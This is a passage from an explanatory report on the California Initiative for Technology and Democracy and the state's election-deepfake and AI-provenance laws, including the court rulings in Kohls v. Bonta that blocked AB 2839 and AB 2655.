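# The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy and California's election-deepfake laws

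## The group: its founding, leadership, funding and bills

The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy (CITED) is a small advocacy group that works on state laws about artificial intelligence, social media and elections. California Common Cause, the state branch of a national good-government organisation, launched it in November 2023. Within a year California had enacted two bills that CITED had campaigned for, AB 2839 on deceptive election media and AB 2655 on the duties of online platforms. They became some of the most contested election-deepfake laws in the United States. (A deepfake is audio, video or an image digitally made or altered so that it falsely appears to record what a person said or did.) Courts have since blocked both laws, and in September 2026 the state rewrote AB 2839 through another bill, AB 502.

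### Founding and leadership

CITED launched on Election Day, 7 November 2023, a year before the presidential election. In its press release, *Groundbreaking New Institute Launched to Combat Dangers of AI & Disinformation* (2023), California Common Cause argued that Congress would not act in time and that state legislators had no nonpartisan authority on these threats to consult. CITED would draft state bills, analyse other people's, advise legislators and journalists, and educate voters, so from the start it was both an expert adviser and a lobby for its own proposals.

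The group claimed bipartisan leadership, and its board included Sam Blakeslee, a former Republican minority leader. Gail Pellerin, the Democrat who chaired the Assembly Elections Committee, spoke at the launch. A few months later she was carrying AB 2839, which her committee and others approved. KQED (2023), the San Francisco public broadcaster, reported that CITED claimed to be the first state-level organisation of its kind. It was then called the California Institute for Technology and Democracy, but "Institute" had become "Initiative" by the 2024 legislative session.

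Jonathan Mehta Stein, a civil rights lawyer, founded CITED during his five years as executive director of California Common Cause, according to his contributor biography, Tech Policy Press' *Jonathan Mehta Stein*. USA Today's *As the cradle of tech, California looks to be leader* describes him as a co-founder. At the launch, he listed digital watermarking, deepfake labelling and algorithmic transparency as ideas under study, according to Tech Brew's *New AI watchdog hopes to thwart 2024 disinformation campaigns* (2023). Watermarking and labelling were in bills by the following spring.

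It is unclear who has run the group since then. In July 2025 the moderator of a Sacramento panel, transcribed in Capitol Weekly's *Special Episode* (2025), introduced Stein as CITED's executive director. Three months later Drew Liebert and David Evan Harris signed *California Is Getting its ‘AI Act’ Together* (2025) as its director and senior policy advisor, respectively. Liebert's biography at Tech Policy Press, *Drew Liebert*, describes him as the founding director. None of these sources gives dates for either man's post, so Liebert may have succeeded Stein, or the two may have held different jobs at the same time. The parent organisation also has a new executive director, Darius Kemp, according to Ballotpedia's *California Common Cause*.

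Liebert was chief counsel to the Assembly Judiciary Committee for almost two decades, and three of CITED's four bills in 2024 had to pass that committee. He later served as chief of staff to the Senate majority leader. Common Cause's undated board list, *Our People*, also lists him as a board member of California Common Cause and of the California Privacy Protection Agency, the state's privacy regulator. Harris teaches and writes at the University of California, Berkeley, and advises the Brennan Center on AI and elections. Stein told the 2025 panel that Harris travels constantly between San Francisco and Brussels to keep in touch with European Union regulators. CITED modelled one of its first bills on the EU's AI Act.

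### Legal status and money

Liebert and Harris describe CITED as a project of California Common Cause. Ballotpedia classifies the parent organization as a 501(c)(4), the US tax category for nonprofits that may lobby without a fixed limit.

The clearest record of funding for CITED itself shows a $450,000 grant from the Packard Foundation, made in 2024 for 36 months. The foundation's entry, *Common Cause Education Fund* (2024), gives the purpose as core support for CITED, meaning general running costs. The recipient was the Common Cause Education Fund, which Common Cause describes as a 501(c)(3), a type of charity that tax rules allow to do only a limited amount of lobbying.

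Pluribus News' *Omidyar Network funding pro-regulation groups to counter Big Tech lobbying* identifies a second funder of CITED's parent, California Common Cause: Omidyar Network, the philanthropic firm of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and his wife Pam. Omidyar Network had put more than $10 million into Californian nonprofits, researchers and companies over roughly 18 months. The article does not specify California Common Cause's share or whether any of it reached CITED. None of these records gives CITED's total budget or a full list of its donors. CalMatters' *California Initiative for Technology & Democracy*, part of a legislative database, lists no campaign donations, gifts or travel payments from the group.

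Adam Kovacevich, who heads the tech-industry coalition Chamber of Progress, told Pluribus News that funding many nonprofits from one source creates "kind of an echo chamber". Anamitra Deb of Omidyar Network responded that its spending is tiny compared with what the industry can afford. Both points can be true, and Kovacevich's can be partly checked by looking at who supported CITED's 2025 bill, discussed below.

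### The 2019 law and the legal obstacles

California already had a law on election deepfakes, AB 730, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in 2019 and which became section 20010 of the Elections Code. It banned distributing deceptively altered media of a candidate within 60 days of an election, unless the material carried a statement disclosing the alteration. The Fulcrum's *Deepfakers beware* reported that Texas had passed a similar law a few weeks earlier, and that some legal scholars doubted whether either law would survive. Rick Hasen, then a law professor at the University of California, Irvine, saw "serious constitutional questions". Assemblymember Marc Berman, who wrote AB 730, also carried AB 2655 five years later. As of 2024, AB 730's restriction was due to expire on 1 January 2027, according to the digest in the California Legislature's *Political advertisements* (2024).

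The proposals in *Our Agenda*, CITED's programme for 2024, show what the group thought was missing from AB 730, the 2019 law, although the document does not mention it by name. They would protect election officials as well as candidates. They would also put duties on social media platforms, whereas the 2019 law dealt with the people who spread the material, and require AI companies to mark their output at the source, so that nobody had to work out afterwards whether a clip was real. In its launch material, CITED complained more broadly about the lack of federal action.

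*Democracy On Edge in the Digital Age*, CITED's white paper of January 2024, discusses two legal obstacles, the First Amendment and Section 230. Under the First Amendment, courts normally apply strict scrutiny to a law that restricts speech because of its content, upholding it only if it serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. Section 230 is a federal statute that stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what its users post. The agenda describes both AB 2655 and AB 2839 as acting "in a narrowly tailored way that respects the First Amendment". Courts use "narrowly tailored" to describe a law that passes this kind of First Amendment test, so CITED was plainly writing with a lawsuit in mind.

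### The 2024 package

In California, a bill's sponsor is the outside organisation that proposes it and campaigns for it, and its author is the legislator who carries it. In most of the country, the sponsor is the legislator. LegiScan's *California AI Transparency Act* (2025), an entry in a national bill tracker, lists three legislators as the sponsors of a bill that CITED sponsored in the Californian sense.

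CITED listed four sponsored bills for the 2024 session:

| Bill and author | What it would do | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| AB 2839 (Pellerin) | Ban deepfakes that deceive voters about candidates and election officials in mailers, robocalls and TV ads | Became law in September 2024; a court blocked it; AB 502 rewrote it in 2026 |
| AB 2655 (Berman) | Make social media platforms label election deepfakes, and ban the worst close to an election | Became law in September 2024; a court blocked it |
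| AB 3211 (Wicks) | Make AI companies embed provenance data in their output, and platforms display it | Stalled in the Senate on 31 August 2024 |
| SB 1228 (Padilla) | Make platforms seek identity information from their largest users, and label those who refuse | Held in an appropriations committee in 2024 |

Unlike the other bills, SB 1228 concerned accounts rather than content. Influential users who declined to identify themselves could keep posting under the label "identity unverified". CITED argued that this protected anonymous speech while telling readers which prominent users would take responsibility for their posts.

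By CITED's own account, AB 2355, the third deepfake law of September 2024, was not one of its bills, though it may have supported the bill without sponsoring it. CITED's agenda leaves it out, as does the 2024 press release on the package, California Common Cause's *Bills to Address AI’s Threats to Elections Clear First Hurdles*. A 2026 bill analysis, California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California AI Transparency Act* (2026), groups AB 2355 with AB 2839 and AB 2655 as a trio. AB 2355, whose author was Wendy Carrillo, requires political committees to disclose AI-generated or AI-altered material in their advertisements. The Office of Assemblywoman Wendy Carrillo (2024) stressed that it dealt with state campaign committees and gave enforcement to the Fair Political Practices Commission, California's campaign-finance regulator.

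California Common Cause said the four bills had met "massive opposition from the technology industry" and contrasted this with public opinion. In a November 2023 poll by the Institute of Governmental Studies at Berkeley, 84% of California voters were concerned about digital threats to elections, and 73% thought the state government had a responsibility to act. The questions were about action in general, so the poll didn't measure how voters would feel about a ban on a particular video, which is what the courts later considered.

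Alongside the bills, CITED planned seven community forums around the state, each with a local partner. It wanted to reach community leaders first, and especially to prepare communities of colour and voters whose preferred language is not English for disinformation aimed at them.

### Provenance data: AB 3211 and its successor

The two election bills drew the lawsuits, but CITED's longest-running work is on provenance data, which is information attached to a media file about how someone made it and whether they used AI. The first attempt at a provenance bill, AB 3211, was very large. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's staff analysis, *California Provenance, Authenticity and Watermarking Standards* (2024), describes it in 26 numbered points.

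The June 2024 version of the bill would have required every provider of a generative AI system to put an invisible watermark in everything the system produced, and to make it as hard to remove as current techniques allowed. Providers would also have had to offer the public a free way to read the watermark and hire outside experts to try to break it. Platforms with at least a million Californian users would have had to label content as fully synthetic, partly synthetic or not synthetic, and to use the best available techniques to detect synthetic material that had no watermark. Makers of cameras and phones would have had to offer watermarking for real recordings. The maximum penalty was $1 million or 5% of global annual revenue, whichever was greater.

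The opponents were the California Chamber of Commerce, the trade groups TechNet, NetChoice and the Computer and Communications Industry Association, and the civil liberties group Oakland Privacy. The industry coalition's objections were mostly technical. It argued that no program could watermark text, so a requirement to do so was impossible to meet. It also argued that provenance tools help people who want to be honest but do little to stop anyone else, because University of Maryland researchers had broken every available watermarking method and had inserted false marks into images. Oakland Privacy objected that the bill covered everything instead of concentrating on the most harmful content.

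The objection about text was already becoming outdated when the committee met. According to the analysis, Google had announced watermarking for AI-written text the month before. The worry about removal was harder to answer, and the committee's staff largely shared it. Buffy Wicks, the bill's author, replied that the bill did not require perfection and would still make deception harder and riskier. She agreed to cut the penalty to $50,000 per violation, or $500,000 for intentional or grossly negligent ones, and to delay the start to July 2026.

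The bill still failed. The Assembly had passed it by 62 votes to 0, but on 31 August 2024 it went to the Senate's inactive file at the request of Senator Gonzalez. The status line in California Legislature's *California Digital Content Provenance Standards* (2024) records the move but gives no reason for it. A narrower bill by Senator Josh Becker, SB 942, became law that year as the California AI Transparency Act. It requires AI providers with more than a million monthly users to put a hidden, machine-readable disclosure in images, video and audio, and to offer a free tool that detects it. CITED does not include SB 942 in its list of sponsored bills.

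CITED and Wicks came back in 2025 with AB 853, which built on Becker's law. This one was CITED's: the Senate's floor analysis, California Senate Rules Committee's *California AI Transparency Act* (2025), names the group as the bill's source. It puts duties on three kinds of company:

- From 1 January 2027, platforms with more than two million monthly users must check uploaded content for provenance data, show users what it says about AI or camera origin, and let them inspect it. They may not knowingly strip the data out.
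- From the same date, sites that offer AI models for download may not knowingly host a system that leaves out the disclosures Becker's law requires.
- Makers of cameras, phones and voice recorders must embed provenance data by default in devices they first produce for sale in California from 1 January 2028.

Each violation can cost $5,000, and each day counts as a separate violation. The bill also delayed the start of Becker's law from January to August 2026.

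The July version of the bill, described in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *California AI Transparency Act* (2025), also covered web browsers and advertising networks, and would have prohibited tools whose main purpose is to remove disclosures. By September those provisions were gone, and platforms had to deal only with data that follows widely adopted technical standards. The Consumer Technology Association still opposed the bill, arguing that it came before the tools for complying with it were widely available. TechNet, the Recording Industry Association of America, the Computer and Communications Industry Association and California Civil Liberties Advocacy also opposed it.

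The floor analysis lists six supporters, including CITED, which offers a way to test Kovacevich's complaint about echo chambers. Going by the grantees that Pluribus News names, at least three of them have a link to Omidyar money: CITED (through its parent), Tech Oversight California and Consumer Reports. Their funding does overlap, but that doesn't show that the funder decided what any of them said, and Consumer Reports in particular hardly depends on one philanthropist to survive.

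The Senate passed AB 853 by 30 votes to 6, and Newsom signed it on 13 October 2025 (the date on the enacted text, California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act*, 2025). It was a much smaller win for CITED than AB 3211 would have been. AB 3211 would have required platforms to look for fakes without a watermark, while AB 853 only requires them to pass on the information that arrives with a file. If someone strips that data before uploading a deepfake, the platform has nothing to display, the same weakness the industry pointed to in 2024. The law may do more for real footage, since genuine recordings from new cameras will carry evidence of their origin, though only from 2028. The platform duties begin two months after the November 2026 midterm elections.

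Wicks's AB 2713, a cleanup bill, followed in 2026. AB 853 had let platforms meet the inspection duty by allowing users to download a file with its data attached, and copyright owners privately told Wicks that they feared piracy. AB 2713 lets users download the provenance data alone, in a format that nobody can easily attach to unrelated content, which makes it harder for forgers to give a fake the credentials of a real photograph. CITED testified at the bill's hearing in April 2026, when the bill had no formal support or opposition, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. *AB 2713* (2026), an entry on the bill tracker GovBuddy, records a final Assembly vote of 78 to 0 and the governor's approval on 30 September 2026.

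### A wider agenda

By then CITED had moved well beyond elections. It supported a dozen bills in 2025, by Pluribus News' count, on generative AI, automated decisions, social media and privacy, and four became law. Liebert and Harris openly acknowledged that the Legislature had failed to outlaw the sale of precise location data and had shelved a proposal to make companies assess how automated systems affect decisions on housing, jobs and credit. CITED had testified on both subjects that April.

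CalMatters lists 43 bills on which the group has a recorded position. Many are about children and chatbots, one is about toys containing chatbots, and another is about data centres' water use. Most of the entries don't show whether the group sponsored the bill. The list still includes election deepfakes. Harris testified on AB 502 in July 2025, and Leora Gershenzon appeared for CITED at another hearing on it on 28 August 2026, about a month before the bill rewrote AB 2839.

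## AB 2839: the ban on distributing deceptive election media

A parody video led to the court challenge to AB 2839. On 26 July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos as "Mr Reagan", posted "Kamala Harris Campaign Ad PARODY" on X and YouTube. The video reworked one of Harris's presidential campaign ads, using an AI imitation of her voice to make her call herself "the ultimate diversity hire" and say she spent four years learning from a "deep state puppet". Kohls had about 80,000 followers on X. Elon Musk, who owns X, shared the video the same day, and his post drew more than 100 million views, according to Kohls's complaint as cited in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2024).

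Two days later Governor Newsom wrote on X that manipulating a voice in an ad like this one "should be illegal". On 17 September he signed AB 2839, AB 2655 and AB 2355, and posted that he had "just signed a bill to make this illegal", as quoted in X Corp.'s *Answering Brief of Plaintiff-Appellee X Corp* (2026). Musk joked that a professor with a rude made-up name had assured him that "parody is legal in America". Kohls's lawyers repeat the joke on their case page, the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024). They sued the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and its secretary of state, Shirley Weber, minutes after the signing. AB 2839 was an urgency measure and took effect at once. The law firm Skadden's *California Enacts New Laws to Combat AI-Generated Deceptive Election Content* (2024) notes that it was the only one of the three laws in force for the 2024 presidential election.

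AB 2839 was only partly a response to Kohls's parodies and other deepfakes, although John Mendez, the federal judge who heard the case, wrote that the Legislature had enacted it for that reason. Assemblymember Gail Pellerin introduced the bill in February 2024, and the Assembly passed it by 59 votes to 4 before the Harris video existed. In April, CITED was still describing the bill's target as "offline deepfakes", according to the California Assembly Committee on Elections' *AB 2839 (Pellerin)* (2024). The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2839 (Pellerin)* (2024) describes the June version, which exempted satire outright and whose definition of an advertisement listed television, radio, telephone, text and print but not the internet.

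The June version would probably have allowed a parody on YouTube, but the final version covered the internet and exempted satire only if it carried a label. Kohls's lawyers, who are not neutral, say legislators dropped the outright exemption in coordination with Newsom's office. The timing alone doesn't prove that the video caused either change.

### What the law prohibited

Under the enacted text, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2839* (2024), nobody could knowingly distribute, with malice, an advertisement or other election communication containing materially deceptive content. That meant audio or visual media that someone had intentionally created or altered by digital means, so that a reasonable person would wrongly take it for an authentic record. Minor edits, such as a change of brightness, did not count. The content also had to fit one of these descriptions:

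| Subject | False portrayal | Harm it was "reasonably likely" to cause | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate for office in California, including for president | Doing or saying something the candidate did not do or say | Harm to a candidate's reputation or electoral prospects | 120 days before an election |
| Elected official | The same, in connection with a California election | Harm to a candidate, or falsely undermined confidence in a result | 120 days before an election |
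| Elections official | The same, in connection with a California election | Falsely undermined confidence in a result | 120 days before to 60 days after |
| Voting machine, ballot, voting site or other equipment | Any materially false portrayal | Falsely undermined confidence in a result | 120 days before to 60 days after |

"Malice" here means that the distributor knew the content was false or recklessly disregarded the truth, whether or not they acted out of spite. Public officials must prove the same thing when they sue for defamation.

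The law allowed lawsuits by candidates and committees in the election, elections officials and any "recipient", meaning anyone who saw or heard the material. They could seek a court order to stop the distribution, damages and legal fees, but had to prove the violation by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than usual in civil cases. Websites and broadcasters that had not created the content owed no damages, and the law imposed no liability on online services that fall under Section 230. News outlets could show a deepfake if they made clear that it was not real.

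Satirists had to add the words "This video has been manipulated for purposes of satire or parody", or the equivalent for an image or audio. In a video the label had to stay on screen throughout, in letters at least as large as any other text. Audio needed a spoken label at the start and end, and every two minutes in longer recordings. Candidates who faked footage of themselves needed a similar label.

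The Harris video easily meets most of these conditions. Harris was a candidate, she had not said the words, and Kohls knew that because he had made the clip. The line about a "diversity hire" could plainly hurt her with some voters. He posted the video 102 days before the election, which was inside the window, but the law did not yet exist, so only distribution from 17 September onwards could have broken it. The title included the word "PARODY", but Kohls had not used the required label.

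It is hard to say whether a reasonable person would have believed the Harris video was real, and the state never settled on an answer. Its lawyers wrote in September 2024 that a voter who came across the video could have believed it. In 2025 they argued that the plaintiffs' parodies did not purport to be authentic and so fell outside the law. When asked about the Harris video at the hearing that August, the state's counsel took no position.

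The drafting of AB 2839 made the labeling requirement harder on satirists. Only parody that a reasonable person would believe needed a label, because other parody was not materially deceptive. Satirists therefore had to guess beforehand whether a reasonable person would believe their work.

### The preliminary injunction

Mendez blocked almost all of AB 2839 on 2 October 2024, 15 days after it took effect. To get a preliminary injunction, Kohls had to show that he was likely to win. Mendez, who called the law "a hammer instead of a scalpel", thought he was, because the law restricted speech by its content and counter-speech was a less restrictive remedy. Counter-speech means answering a false message with a true one.

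Some of Mendez's reasoning in this first order is weak. He suggested that the law was so broad that AI-generated estimates of voter turnout could break it by undermining confidence in a result, but a turnout figure isn't obviously a false portrayal of an official or a ballot. He also cited *New York Times v. Sullivan*, the Supreme Court's 1964 defamation case, for the idea that the Constitution protects even deliberate lies about the government. *Sullivan* protects criticism of government as such, but it lets officials win damages for deliberate lies about their conduct, as the Senate committee's staff had pointed out. Mendez did not use *Sullivan* in his final ruling.

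Kohls had a stronger argument against the label requirement. According to his complaint, letters of the required size would have filled the whole frame of the Harris video. Mendez let only the spoken label for audio stand, and wrote that labelling rules could be constitutional if the state tailored them narrowly. The state did not appeal, according to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute.

The advocacy group Protect Democracy (2024) offered a brief supporting neither side, arguing that many political deepfakes are unprotected speech. Mendez rejected it the day it arrived, according to the *Kohls v. Bonta* docket reproduced by Pollard (2025). The following year, he accepted several outside briefs, including two supporting the state.

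### The final ruling

By 2025 the satirical website The Babylon Bee and another online humorist, Kelly Chang Rickert, had joined the case. Both sides asked for summary judgment, and Mendez ruled for the plaintiffs on 29 August (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment*, 2025).

He first considered how AB 2839 discriminated between messages and between speakers. The law was content-based because it applied only to false material about certain topics, such as candidates and ballots. He also found viewpoint discrimination, which courts treat as especially suspect, because the law punished fakes that harmed a candidate or undermined confidence in an election, but not flattering or reassuring ones. The law treated speakers differently because candidates and broadcasters could use deceptive material with a disclaimer, while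 most other people could not use it at all.

The viewpoint finding is open to some doubt. The text covered harm to "a candidate", who need not be the person in the fake. A fake clip that flatters one candidate can hurt a rival's prospects, so the law probably covered some positive fakes. But it clearly allowed fakes that falsely boosted confidence in an election.

The state compared AB 2839 to the laws against defamation and fraud, which courts accept as exceptions to the First Amendment. Mendez thought it went well beyond both:

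- AB 2839 required only that harm be "reasonably likely", and it counted harm to a candidate's electoral prospects as well as to reputation.
- Fraud requires that somebody relied on the lie and suffered for it. AB 2839 required neither.
- Defamation law limits claims to people whom the statement actually harmed. AB 2839 let almost anyone act as a "censorship czar", in Mendez's phrase, even against a person who had only reposted the material.

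Intent to deceive voters was not enough to fill these gaps. The Supreme Court had held in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), a case about a man who lied about receiving a military medal, that the First Amendment protects some deliberate lies.

Strict scrutiny therefore applied. Mendez accepted that California met the first part of that test because it had a compelling interest in protecting elections from deepfakes. He cited the robocalls that imitated Joe Biden's voice before the 2024 New Hampshire primary and told people not to vote. He also relied on the state's expert, R. Michael Alvarez (no connection to the 2012 case), for evidence that political deepfakes can affect voters' behaviour and their trust in results.

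California lost because of the means it chose. Mendez pointed out that people harmed by a fake can already sue for defamation, invasion of privacy or copyright infringement. Fact-checking and counter-speech were also available, and the state could pay for public education about AI. Under strict scrutiny, California had to show that such alternatives would fail, and in his view it had not explored them before "jumping to complete censorship".

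The state also argued that AB 2839 should survive if its lawful uses outweighed its unlawful ones. Mendez agreed that it had some lawful uses, for example against defamatory or fraudulent deepfakes. But he held that a law that discriminates by viewpoint on its face does so in every application, so AB 2839 could not be upheld by weighing its lawful uses against its unlawful ones.

He then found that the law could cover the plaintiffs' videos, because ordinary people had mistaken some of them for real. The state's own statement that a voter could have believed the Harris video strongly supported this finding. He also wrote that content need only appear authentic "in some respect" to break the law, which leaves out the reasonable person in the statute's definition and makes the law sound broader than it was. He reasoned that the safe harbour's compulsory disclaimer would "kill the joke" in satire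 and force comedians to include a message they did not want, at a size that obscured their own.

Mendez also found the law invalid under the Fourteenth Amendment because it was too vague. This is the hardest part of the ruling to rebut. A fake video of a candidate calling for open borders might please her supporters and repel everyone else, so its maker could not easily know whether it was likely to harm her prospects. If the state's lawyer could not say whether the law covered the video that started the case, an ordinary person had little chance of knowing what it covered.

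Finally, he refused to leave any part of the law in force. He struck down the spoken-label requirement that he had left in place in 2024, because it applied only to candidates portraying themselves. The state asked him to remove only the font-size rule from the satire label requirement. He replied that the law would then require labels on jokes but not on material meant to deceive.

### The narrower laws the judge suggested

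Mendez described several narrower laws that might fare better. California could restrict its ban to false speech that actually causes voter interference, coercion or intimidation. It could limit the ban to demonstrably false statements about when, where or how to vote. Or it could let only candidates sue, and only when unprotected false speech had harmed them.

The second of these would add less than it seems to, because California already prohibits false information about the dates, times and places of voting, according to the California Assembly Committee on Elections. A new law could add faster remedies or address deepfakes specifically, but it would not cover a fake image of a candidate accepting a bribe, one of the examples in AB 2839's findings.

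The two rulings offer conflicting guidance on labels. In 2025 Mendez criticized California for singling out certain speakers instead of requiring labels on deceptive content generally, which seems to invite a general labelling rule. But he also held that compelled disclosures outside commercial speech face strict scrutiny, which would make such a rule harder to defend.

### The case for the law

Pellerin and CITED made their arguments in 2024, before any court ruling. Pellerin told the Assembly committee that millions of voters would not know which images, audio or video to trust. Her evidence included the Biden robocalls and a fake recording from Slovakia's elections, in which people appeared to discuss rigging the vote and which a media blackout made hard to debunk. Mendez accepted that the danger was real. But the robocalls support a narrower law, since they told people not to vote. The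 Slovak recording is better evidence for a wider ban, because counter-speech is of little use when nobody has time to reply.

CITED argued that disclosures were not enough for the worst disinformation and that "we must prevent it from even entering the information ecosystem". It complained that the existing disclosure law applied in few circumstances, set a high burden of proof and covered only media portraying candidates. These are good reasons to extend and strengthen a disclosure law, but they don't show that disclosure fails, which California had to prove to justify a ban.

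The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had objected from the start that the bill burdened people who only passed material on. Legislators partly addressed this by requiring malice and by exempting websites and broadcasters from damages for content they had not made. The Senate committee's staff thought the malice requirement, the limited time window and the high standard of proof made the bill "arguably narrowly tailored". The malice requirement protected people who shared a fake innocently, but not Kohls or anyone else who knowingly shared a fake as a joke.

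The fullest defence of the law came from the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a Washington research centre that works on privacy and civil liberties. The Harvard Cyberlaw Clinic (2025) wrote EPIC's brief, partly to keep future laws possible. The Campaign Legal Center's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025) records that another advocacy group also filed in the law's defence.

EPIC's *Brief of Amicus Curiae the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2025) compared AB 2839 to laws against impersonating government officers, which courts have upheld, in one case under strict scrutiny. A fake video of an elections official giving the wrong voting date does similar damage. The comparison works for the part of the law that covers such videos, and Mendez more or less conceded this by suggesting a ban on false voting information.

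EPIC's other comparison was to misappropriation, the use of another person's name or likeness for one's own benefit. It cited a 1941 Oregon case against a business that had falsely signed a man's name to a letter urging the veto of a regulation. The comparison works less well, because AB 2839 let people sue over the use of a stranger's likeness. EPIC admitted that the law "sweeps more broadly" than misappropriation "in some ways", and Mendez quoted the admission without that qualification.

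EPIC had a stronger argument about counter-speech. In the medal case, the Supreme Court noted that the government could publish a list of real recipients, which would make lies easy to expose, but nobody can publish a list of everything a candidate has said. EPIC also cited 2021 work by Nils Köbis and colleagues, who found that people struggle to spot deepfakes and overestimate their ability to do so. The state's expert added that political deepfakes are "sticky" and spread too fast for governments to counteract.

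The plaintiffs' expert, John Ayers, replied that X already had tools that worked at scale: Community Notes, which are corrections written by users, and the chatbot Grok. Mendez preferred this evidence, as he was entitled to do because the state had the burden of proof. But the existence of a correction tool does not show that corrections reach the people who saw the fake, or reach them before they vote, and the ruling cites no measurement of either. Summary judgment is for cases without a genuine dispute about important facts, and the two experts do seem to have had such a dispute.

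EPIC also urged Mendez to test each prohibition separately, because nobody had ever enforced the law and its critics were relying on hypothetical cases. He largely did not, and in the final ruling he considered only whether the label provisions could survive alone. He did not separately assess the ban on faking elections officials, which had the strongest legal precedents behind it, although in 2024 he had called it suspect for the same reasons as the rest. EPIC took no position on whether the law was constitutional as applied to Kohls.

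### The reach of the order and the appeal

The 2025 ruling used sweeping language but gave limited relief. It permanently bars Bonta and Weber from enforcing AB 2839 "against the named plaintiffs", meaning Kohls, The Babylon Bee and Rickert. The 2024 injunction had no such limit, and Mendez did not explain the change. Both orders were also directed at state officials, although the law gave most of the power to sue to candidates, committees and ordinary viewers. In principle, a viewer could still have sued another satirist, but the suit would have faced a federal ruling that the whole law was unconstitutional.

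The state appears not to have appealed the ruling on AB 2839. It filed an appeal with the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, on 19 September 2025, but the arguments there concern AB 2655. X Corp. quotes the state's opening brief as saying that the appeal is "solely" about how AB 2655 treats platforms, and Kohls's lawyers describe their side's response only in terms of that law. The Legislature made the next change to AB 2839, rewriting it through AB 502.

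## AB 2655 and AB 2355: duties for platforms and political advertisers

AB 2839 applied to people who spread election deepfakes, while AB 2655, which CITED also sponsored, put duties on the platforms that host them. AB 2655 was struck down because of Section 230 before any court ruled on whether it violated the First Amendment. AB 2355, which Newsom signed on the same day, requires much less. Political committees must disclose their use of AI in advertisements.

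### What AB 2655 required

The enacted text, the California Legislature's *Defending Democracy from Deepfake Deception Act of 2024* (2024), covered any public website or app with at least a million Californian users in the previous 12 months. That included social media, video sites, search engines and advertising networks. The definition of materially deceptive content was nearly the same as in AB 2839, and the platform's duty depended on the subject and the date:

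| Duty | Materially deceptive content | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Remove | A candidate falsely shown doing or saying something, if likely to harm a candidate's reputation or electoral prospects | 120 days before an election until election day |
| Remove | An elections official or elected official falsely shown doing or saying something, if likely to falsely undermine confidence in a result | The same, plus 60 days afterwards for elections officials |
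| Label | The same material, posted outside the removal period | From six months before an election until election day, or 60 days later for content about elections officials, voting equipment or the count |
| Label | Other deceptive content in an advertisement or election communication, such as fake footage of a voting machine | The same |

The label had to read "This video has been manipulated and is not authentic", or the equivalent for an image or audio. Users had to be able to click on it for an explanation.

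None of these duties began until somebody reported a post. Even then, the operative text required removal only if the platform knew that the content met the law's conditions or recklessly disregarded that fact. The digest printed with the statute and the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Defending Democracy from Deepfake Deception Act of 2024* (2024), an analysis of the June version, instead describe a duty to "block the posting" of deepfakes. Once a platform had removed something, it also had to remove copies that it discovered or that others pointed out.

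"Candidate" meant only someone running for president, vice president, Congress, the state legislature, the Board of Equalization (a state tax body) or a statewide office such as governor. Common Cause illustrated the bill with a fake video of a local mayor taking a bribe just before Election Day. The final text probably didn't cover that video unless the mayor was running for one of the listed offices, because a fake of an elected official counted only if it threatened confidence in an election result. Common Cause's other example, a county elections official falsely shown saying that hackers had got into the voting machines, fits the law well.

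AB 2655 exempted satire and parody without requiring a label, so it restricted comedians less than AB 2839 did, but it did not define either term. As under AB 2839, news outlets could show deepfakes and candidates could fake footage of themselves if they included a disclosure.

### One report, step by step

Suppose AB 2655 were in force in October 2026 and a fake video of a candidate for governor accepting a bribe appeared on X. A voter in Fresno reports it at 9 a.m. on Monday 5 October, 29 days before the election.

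1. X has to work out who is in the video, whether she is a candidate, whether the event happened, whether a reasonable person would believe the footage and whether it is likely to hurt her. It also has to decide whether the video is satire.
2. By 9 p.m. on Tuesday, 36 hours after the report, X must tell the voter what it has or has not done.
3. By 9 a.m. on Thursday, 72 hours after the report, X must have removed the video if it qualifies.
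4. If X leaves it up, the voter can't sue. The candidate can, but only if she has made a report herself and X has not answered in time, has not acted or has given an answer she disagrees with. The attorney general, a district attorney or a city attorney can sue without having reported anything.
5. The court gives the case priority. It can order X to remove the video but can't award damages, and whoever sues must prove the violation by clear and convincing evidence.

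The person who posted the video has no claim under AB 2655 if X removes it by mistake. Platforms could be sued under the law for leaving a post up but not for taking it down, an imbalance that was central to their case.

If the video had appeared in mid-June, X would have had to label it instead of removing it. The period when labelling was enough was short, though, because California holds a primary as well as a general election, and each has its own 120-day removal period. The legislative findings refer to restrictions "for a limited time", but in 2026 the removal duty would have run from 2 February to 2 June and again from 6 July to 3 November, about two-thirds of the year.

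### The platforms' lawsuits

Kohls had sued over AB 2655 as well as AB 2839. X Corp., The Babylon Bee and Rumble, a video platform popular with conservative commentators, then sued too, and Judge Mendez heard the cases together. X Corp. and Rumble could invoke Section 230 as well as the Constitution because they host other people's posts, while The Babylon Bee, Kohls and Rickert relied on constitutional claims alone. Rickert said the law had stopped her from reposting the Harris parody and posting AI-generated images of Donald Trump's arrest, according to Alliance Defending Freedom's *Answering Brief of Appellees Rumble Inc., Rumble Canada Inc., The Babylon Bee* (2026).

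The platforms argued that nobody could make these decisions at scale. Rumble receives about 12,000 hours of new video a day, moderates it with human reviewers and knows of no software that can tell whether a clip is "materially deceptive". X Corp. reported some 170 billion posts a year and 224 million user reports in the first half of 2024. But those reports came from around the world and concerned every kind of content, so they give little indication of how many reports AB 2655 would have produced.

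Mendez accepted that at least 866 people would count as "candidates" in 2026. That finding appears wrong, because X Corp.'s breakdown includes 57 county clerks and 482 city clerks, whose offices are not on the statute's list. The law protected clerks as elections officials, and the number of candidates was closer to 330. Whatever the number, a platform had to identify only the person in a reported post. It would have been much harder to find out whether that person had really said the words in the clip, perhaps at a private meeting.

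### The two Section 230 arguments

Legislators knew that Section 230 was a problem for AB 2655. The first version of the bill, in February 2024, stated that it did not alter platforms' immunity, but the March version omitted that statement. The Senate committee later predicted a challenge.

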